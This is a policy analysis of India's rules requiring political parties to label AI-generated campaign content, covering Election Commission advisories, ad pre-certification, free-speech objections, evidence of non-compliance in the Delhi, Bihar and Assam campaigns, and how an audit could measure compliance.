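A percentage is easier to enforce than the word "prominent", because an official can measure whether a label fills a tenth of the screen, while people can disagree about what counts as prominent. But calling the advisory weak and the IT Rules binding is too simple. The two apply to different people, so a party cannot excuse a small label by pointing out that the ministry dropped the percentage from the rules. The Commission can also use paragraph 16A to enforce the advisory, although it is unlikely to do so.

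The IT Rules are binding, but their penalty for a missing label is limited. A platform that breaks them can lose its legal protection, which hurts it only if the content is unlawful for some other reason. If a party uploads a flattering, harmless AI portrait of its leader and the platform knowingly leaves it unlabelled, the platform may have failed in its due diligence, but nobody has an obvious claim against it over the portrait. Neither regime therefore has a convincing penalty for leaving harmless content unlabelled.

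He suggests either a standing order under Article 324 or new rules under the Conduct of Elections Rules, 1961, but only the new rules would help. A standing order would rest on the same power as the October advisory, which already applies until further orders. It could state the penalties more clearly, which would be an improvement, but the Commission can do that today by amending the advisory.

Statutory rules would have a firmer basis, but they would move control of the labelling standard from an independent body to ministers whose own party must obey it. Under section 169 of the Representation of the People Act, the central government makes election rules after consulting the Commission. Fines or prison terms would most likely need an Act of Parliament. Section 127A of the same Act already requires printed election posters and pamphlets to name their printer and publisher, with up to six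 months in prison for violations. Extending that section to synthetic content would be more natural than writing a new code.

### Certifying advertisements before publication

The Commission has one power that applies before voters see anything, which is to require advance certification of political advertisements. A manual by the Election Commission of India (2024) lists among its standing instructions a Supreme Court order of 13 April 2004 on political advertisements on television and cable. The Commission later extended advance certification to other media. In March 2026 it ordered parties, candidates and anyone else placing a political advertisement to obtain approval from a Media Certification and Monitoring Committee, as reported in News On AIR's *EC mandates pre certification of political ads on electronic and digital media* (2026). The order covers television, radio, public screens,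 electronic newspapers, bulk text messages, voice messages and social media.

A committee that receives an unlabelled synthetic advertisement can withhold approval until the applicant adds a label. For paid material, certification is better than removal because the correction comes before publication. It also covers voice messages, which is useful because parties made so many cloned-voice calls in 2024. In Tamil Nadu, applicants could expect a decision within 48 hours and appeal to a state committee and then to the Commission, according to Deccan Chronicle.

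The Commission's training slides exempt ordinary posts from certification, so a party can avoid the committee by posting a synthetic video on its own handle and letting supporters share it. If the party pays the platform to promote the video, it would reasonably count as an advertisement. Even then, the committee must recognise AI content that the applicant has not declared, using procedures designed for conventional advertisements.

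The consultant would require AI-generated campaign material to be certified and to have the certificate's number embedded in the file. To protect free speech, he would apply this only to paid or promoted material from parties and candidates. Such material already needs certification, so the main addition is the number, which would let anyone check whether a circulating advertisement was the approved version.

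One petitioner wanted to go further, asking that the Commission pre-certify every political advertisement made with AI tools and that the Model Code prohibit undisclosed AI content (Supreme Court of India, 2025).

### Objections on free speech

Article 19 of the Constitution protects free speech and lets the state restrict it only through "law", on listed grounds that include public order, decency and defamation but not fair elections. The *Kanhiya Lal Omar* ruling supports the Commission's power to issue general directions, but it also makes clear that not every rule of conduct is legislation. A party punished for breaching the labelling requirement could therefore argue that an advisory is not the kind of law that may limit speech. The Commission could reply that its authority comes from the Constitution itself, and that a label adds information without stopping anyone from speaking. This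 reply is persuasive for labelling requirements but less so for requirements to remove content.

A large notice on a parody can spoil the joke, and the quoted clauses of the October advisory contain no exception for humour. The duty to label applies only to parties and their campaigns, though, and a spoiled joke is a small loss for them. Independent satirists have no duty under the advisory, but the IT Rules can affect them if their work looks real. Platforms must use technical tools to block deceptive portrayals of people or events, and Hogan Lovells lists no exemption for satire. If those tools cannot distinguish satire from deception, they will block some satire too.

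Critics also fear that platforms will remove too much. A platform can lose its legal protection by ignoring a valid order but risks little more than annoying a user by deleting a lawful post, so it has a strong incentive to delete when it has only three hours to decide. Defenders can reply that the deadline applies only to orders from courts and authorised officials, a safeguard that the Supreme Court established in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015) so that platforms would not have to judge every complaint. During an election, though, those officials may answer to a government that is campaigning. A quick appeal would help more than a longer deadline, because restoring a post after polling day does not help the party that made it.

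Certification is the clearest case of prior restraint, which is official control of speech before publication. A 48-hour wait is tolerable a month before the vote but can prevent a timely reply in the last days of a campaign. The existing system limits this harm by covering only advertisements and allowing appeals. The consultant accepts that, of his proposals, extending certification to synthetic content would be the most vulnerable to constitutional challenge. If the Commission could not guarantee strict deadlines and fast appeals, he would drop the extension and rely on disclosure.

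## Have parties complied, and what has the Commission done?

Parties have repeatedly published unlabelled AI content since January 2025, some of it on their official handles. Nobody has measured how often. The Commission does not appear to have penalised any party solely for a missing label. Police and courts have acted against several AI videos, but on grounds such as insult, deception and hatred, which apply whether or not a video has a label.

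### Delhi, January and February 2025

The Model Code took effect in Delhi on 7 January 2025, nine days before the January advisory, and the city voted on 5 February. Deccan Herald reported that the Aam Aadmi Party (AAP), which then governed Delhi, had allegedly put the posts behind the police case on its X handle on 10 and 13 January, before the advisory. One was a scene from a 1990s Bollywood film in which the villains had the faces of BJP leaders and discussed the coming election, according to Lokmat Times' *Delhi Police Files FIR Against AAP Over AI-Generated Photos and Videos*. Only the May 2024 advisory was in force at the time, so AAP had no duty to label the clip.

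The police gave few details. Asianet Newsable's *Delhi police file FIR against AAP over AI videos targeting PM Modi* mentions several cases and lists the Indian Penal Code among the laws cited, probably by mistake, since the code was no longer in force. No reply from AAP or outcome seems to be on record. Police alleged that the posts aimed to mislead the public and tarnish the image of Modi and Shah. Few viewers would mistake a film villain with a politician's face for a real recording, so a label would have done little to address the complaint.

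Both parties kept making such videos. In *Deepfakes To Misinformation*, published on the eve of the vote, Rizwan (2025) describes an AAP series that put its leader Arvind Kejriwal's face on a comedian hosting a talent show, with BJP candidates as the contestants. The BJP answered with an animated talent show. The two parties had also traded altered clips from the web series *Panchayat*, which they marked as spoofs. The BJP posted its clip on 29 December, before the advisory. Marking a clip as a spoof does not disclose that AI made it, so the notice would not clearly have met the January standard.

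AAP's clearest failure to comply was a video of a palace that it presented as Modi's new official residence. It shared the video after the advisory and while the Model Code applied. BOOM and the Deepfakes Analysis Unit found unnatural water and odd reflections and concluded that the footage was entirely synthetic. Alt News' *AAP shares AI-generated video calling it PM Modi's new residence 'Rajmahal'* (2025) also identified it as AI-generated. The post conflicted with both the May 2024 warning against misleading content and the new request for labels, but the Commission is not known to have acted on it.

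### Bihar before the Model Code

AI videos had become a routine part of campaigning in Bihar by August 2025. For *Loudspeakers To Language Models*, published by BOOM, Rizwan and Srivastava (2025) interviewed party workers and consultants there almost six weeks before the Model Code took effect. A consultant on the social media team of Janata Dal (United), the party of chief minister Nitish Kumar, said the team had made 16 or 17 AI videos of the comic-book hero Chacha Chaudhary admiring the state's development. One had more than 400,000 views and no AI watermark. The January advisory had no exception for cartoons, even though one like this is unlikely to deceive anyone.

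A consultancy called Political Hub sent voters WhatsApp videos in which an AI-generated Modi addressed them in their own dialects. Its director, Raj Abhishek, acknowledged that the videos had no watermark and that voters often could not tell such material from real speeches. Another firm, Rajyatantra, said it kept audit trails of its AI content and disclosed the source on social media.

AI videos were also cheap to make, and production was widely spread. A worker for the opposition Rashtriya Janata Dal (RJD) said a one-minute AI video cost 2,000 to 3,000 rupees, about a third of the price of hiring actors and filming. The BJP was training volunteers to make videos with free tools, and its workshops included reminders about the Information Technology Act. A party that relies on many volunteers will find it harder to check every label than one with a small central studio.

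None of this proves a breach that the Commission could easily have punished. Rizwan and Srivastava judged that the January advisory had no real force outside the Model Code period. Their interviews show how campaigns behaved when they had little to fear, so they are weak evidence of what the same teams did in October and November.

The Commission responded to some AI content during these months. In August it publicly rebutted a Congress video alleging vote theft as misleading, LatestLY (2025) reported. In mid-September, officers in all 243 constituencies received instructions to monitor labelling, according to Patna Press' *India's Election Commission Mandates Labels on AI-Generated Election Videos and Images* (2025). No findings from this monitoring seem to be public.

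The largest dispute concerned a 36-second AI video of Modi and his late mother, which Congress's Bihar unit posted on 10 September. Three days later, Delhi police registered a case against unnamed persons on charges including forgery and defamation, according to BOOM's *FIR Filed Against Congress for AI Clip on PM Modi, Late Mother*. On 17 September the Patna High Court ordered the video's removal. Congress denied disrespecting Modi's mother (NDTV's *Remove PM Modi's Mother's AI Video, Patna High Court Tells Congress* (2025)), but the Bihar unit deleted the video, according to Patna Press' *Patna HC Cracks Down on Congress AI Video Targeting PM Modi's Mother* (2025). The judges based their interim order on dignity and the humiliation of "a sizeable class of persons", according to SCC Online's *AI generated video of PM Modi*, and this reasoning would apply equally to a labelled video.

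### Bihar after 24 October

The day after the Commission issued the October advisory, the BJP's legal cell complained to it about an AI video on the Facebook account of Tejashwi Yadav, the RJD leader. IANS's *BJP files complaint against Tejashwi Yadav over AI-generated video* reports that the BJP accused him of defaming Nitish Kumar and the deputy chief minister, Samrat Choudhary. The party asked for penal action, for the video's removal, and for Meta to preserve the metadata so that investigators could trace the maker. The complaint cited the Model Code, which had been in force for more than two weeks, and section 123(4) of the Representation of the People Act, on false statements about candidates. In IANS's account, the BJP did not rely on the new labelling rule, although a breach of it would have been easier to prove. No decision by the Commission is known.

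Bihar police were more active. By 29 October their Economic Offences Unit had registered 21 FIRs, six of them over deepfakes, and had identified 17 links to AI videos, according to Patna Press' *EOU Files FIRs Against BJP, Congress and RJD for Hate Posts* (2025). The unit accused the BJP, Congress and RJD of spreading religious and caste hatred through verified accounts. It sent platforms takedown notices for the 17 videos, but Patna Press did not report who had posted them. Police cited the Representation of the People Act, the Information Technology Act and the Model Code in the 21 cases. Apparently none concerned a missing label.

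The unit's figures need some caution. It reported watching 135 accounts, but the three groups it listed add up to 145. It also reported that platforms had removed 184 posts and links after receiving notices. Five days later, on 3 November, Patna Press' *Bihar EOU Takes Strong Action Against Fake AI Videos Ahead of Polls* (2025) described 184 posts and accounts as identified, with action only beginning. The platforms had blocked all 17 AI videos by then, but without the time of each notice and removal, it is unclear whether blocking took hours or days.

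Police action continued after the vote. By December, Patna Press reported, police had identified almost two dozen people accused of repeatedly spreading misinformation and disruptive content, and expected to make arrests. The accusations were against individuals and again concerned what they had posted.

No count of labelled and unlabelled party posts seems to exist for Bihar. The two civil society studies that came closest to a systematic look at online campaigning there examined money rather than labelling. Chowdhury (2025), in *Monetised Reels To Shadow Ads*, reports that one study found 76 candidates with active Facebook or Instagram accounts, 11 of whom were earning money from the platforms or were in their creator programmes. The other put official political advertising on Meta's platforms at 78 million rupees and found about 30 million more spent through fan pages, anonymous attack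 pages and pages posing as news outlets. More than a quarter of the identified spending therefore went through pages that a check of party accounts would miss.

### The 2026 state elections

The October advisory was in force throughout the campaigns for the five Assembly elections of spring 2026, but the Model Code took effect only on 15 March, when the Commission announced the elections. Both main studies of AI content in these campaigns include posts from before that date.

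The news site The Quint searched social media using a range of keywords and found about 19 AI-generated videos from January to April, linked to all the elections except Puducherry's (*AI Videos Spread Unchecked During State Elections, Defying Labelling Rules*, 2026). Neither the people who posted the videos nor the platforms had labelled any of them. Official handles of the BJP, Congress and DMK had shared several, including harmless videos about manifestos and welfare schemes and a BJP Assam reel celebrating UNESCO's recognition of a royal burial site. The Quint called the parties' unlabelled posts a direct violation of the Commission's guidelines. This is fair for party posts made after 15 March, and arguably for earlier ones. However, the search also found clips from meme pages and independent creators, whom the advisory does not bind.

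The Foundation Diaspora in Action for Human Rights and Democracy (DAHRD), a Netherlands-based advocacy group, studied only Assam. It analysed more than 2,400 posts on Facebook, Instagram and X from November 2025 to early April 2026, and described a network of 273 accounts (Rizwan, *The Reel Election*, 2026). Scroll's *Ahead of Assam polls, AI-generated disinformation targeted Muslims, state Congress chief* reports that DAHRD classed 432 Facebook and Instagram posts as "very likely" or "likely" AI-generated. Counterview's *Report on AI-weaponised disinformation and institutional failure in the 2026 Assam election* (2026) calls all 432 "confirmed", which is stronger than DAHRD's grading.

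The 432 posts drew 45.4 million views, of which 40.2 million went to 102 posts by a single Instagram account, politooons. DAHRD describes politooons as a coordinated operation that promoted the BJP's themes. The labelling duty could extend to the account if it worked for the party, but a similar message does not prove that it did.

The BJP's Assam unit itself posted an AI video of the state's Congress leader, Gaurav Gogoi, meeting Pakistan's army chief, and another of him reciting Pakistan's national anthem, according to The Quint's *Assam Polls See Spike in AI Hate Content*. Both date from January, before the Model Code took effect. In an earlier review of 100 posts, Alt News found AI videos of Gogoi on the same account, including one from September 2025.

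In February the unit posted a video that combined real footage of chief minister Himanta Biswa Sarma handling rifles with AI images of Muslim men as his targets. It had more than a million views within hours, and the party deleted it after public criticism. Scroll reports that Sarma later told an interviewer the video "was correct" but should have identified the men as Bangladeshis. He did not address the use of AI or the lack of a label in his answer.

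DAHRD also alleged 119 breaches of the Model Code, rating 84 as high severity and linking 15 to Sarma's personal account. It found no public penalty or takedown in any of these cases and said the posts were still online weeks later. The classifications are DAHRD's own, and no court or election official has tested them. The monitoring began more than four months before the Model Code took effect, so the total is hard to interpret without the date of each post. The claim that the posts stayed online is easier to trust, because anyone with the links could have checked it. No reply from the Commission to DAHRD seems to be on record.

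### What the Commission reported

On 19 April, ten days after Assam voted, the Commission published figures that suggest far more activity. It reported in a press note that officials had identified and acted on more than 11,000 social media posts and links in the five elections since 15 March, or roughly 300 a day. The action included removals, FIRs, clarifications and rebuttals.

The press note does not break down these actions, so its total counts a rebuttal that left a post online the same as a removal. The posts fall into broad categories: breaches of the Model Code, threats to law and order, and false claims about the voting process. The Commission did not state how many involved AI, how many lacked a label or how many came from parties. Its total is therefore compatible with DAHRD's allegation, since officials could have acted on 11,000 posts without acting on any of the 119.

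During this period, Kerala police registered a case against X and one of its users, rather than a party, over an AI-generated video that portrayed Modi and the Commission in a misleading and defamatory way, according to OECD's *Kerala Police Investigate AI-Generated Defamatory Video Targeting PM and Election Commission* (2026).

In its press note, the Commission applied the three-hour limit to platforms rather than parties, and gave no figures on whether either met it.

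Its other large figure comes from C-Vigil, an app the public can use to report breaches of the Model Code. Users filed 323,099 complaints, and officials resolved about 96% of them within the 100-minute target. This shows that the Commission can handle complaints quickly and record how long they take, but it provides little evidence about labelling. BOOM reported that an earlier version of the app did not accept complaints about online violations, and the Commission did not state how many of the 2026 complaints concerned social media.

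### Why there is no compliance rate

None of the published counts is enough to calculate a compliance rate, because none includes both the total number of AI items that parties and candidates used and the number that were properly labelled.

| Count | Source of the posts | AI items | Information on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bihar police, 2025 | Police monitoring | 17 video links | None |
| The Quint, 2026 | Keyword search, four states | About 19 videos | None labelled |
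| DAHRD, 432-post count | More than 2,400 posts, Assam | 432 | 172 reported as unlabelled |
| DAHRD, 158-post count | 8,635 posts, Assam | 158 | No total reported |
| Election Commission of India, 2026 | Official monitoring, five elections | Not separated | None |

The Quint's 19 unlabelled videos don't show how often parties complied, because The Quint found them by keyword search and only some came from parties. Even if all 19 had come from parties, the compliance rate would depend on how many AI videos parties published. It would be 98% if they had published 1,000 and labelled the rest, and zero if they had published only those 19. A random sample of party AI videos with the same result would be strong evidence of poor compliance, since the chance of drawing 19 unlabelled videos would be under 5% if parties labelled even 15% of them.

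The share of AI posts in DAHRD's figures depends heavily on the sample. Of its two counts for Assam before the same election, one found 158 AI posts, or 1.8% of the posts analysed, and the other found 432, or about 18%. The label figures are also incomplete. Rizwan reports that 172 of the 432 AI posts were unlabelled, 64 on Facebook and 108 on Instagram, but also writes that most of the AI posts had no disclosure, so the other 260 can't be assumed to have had labels.

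### What an audit would need

An auditor would first need a complete list of posts from which to draw a random sample. Official handles are easy to list, and Chowdhury notes that candidates already give the Commission their social media accounts. The auditor would have to copy posts as soon as they appear, because parties delete embarrassing ones, as Congress did in Bihar and the BJP did in Assam. WhatsApp messages and phone calls are harder to collect, so the Commission could use the internal records that Joy (2025) describes. But a party that hides its use of AI may also leave it out of those records.

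Estimating a compliance rate to within five percentage points, at the usual 95% confidence level, would require a sample of about 385 items of AI content. If AI content were as common on party accounts as in DAHRD's two samples, an auditor would have to screen roughly 2,100 to 21,000 posts to find that many.

The detection method must also be public, because small errors can badly distort the result. Suppose a party publishes 1,000 posts, makes 100 of them with AI, and labels 60 of those, so its true compliance rate is 60%. A detector that catches 90% of the unlabelled AI posts will find 36 of the 40. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 900 ordinary posts, it adds 45 false cases. The auditor would count 60 labelled posts and 81 apparent violations, and report a compliance rate of 43%. Human review of every flagged post would reduce the error. The auditor would also have to decide whether a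 colour correction counts as AI alteration. The audit should report separately whether a label exists, whether it meets the 10% minimum and whether the maker's name appears.

An audit of enforcement needs a record of each complaint that shows the post, the alleged breach, who received notice and when, what action followed, and when any removal took place. Auditors cannot test compliance with the three-hour rule without the times of notice and removal. The Bihar studies recommended that the Commission open its communications with social media companies to public scrutiny, which would supply part of this record.

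No plan for such an audit in the 2027 state elections seems to be public. The warnings so far concern a different problem, AI videos made to deceive voters, which their makers will not label. Nanjappa reported in October 2026 that intelligence agencies expected "anti-national elements" to circulate AI videos of leading politicians, and were watching Punjab, Uttar Pradesh and Manipur most closely.
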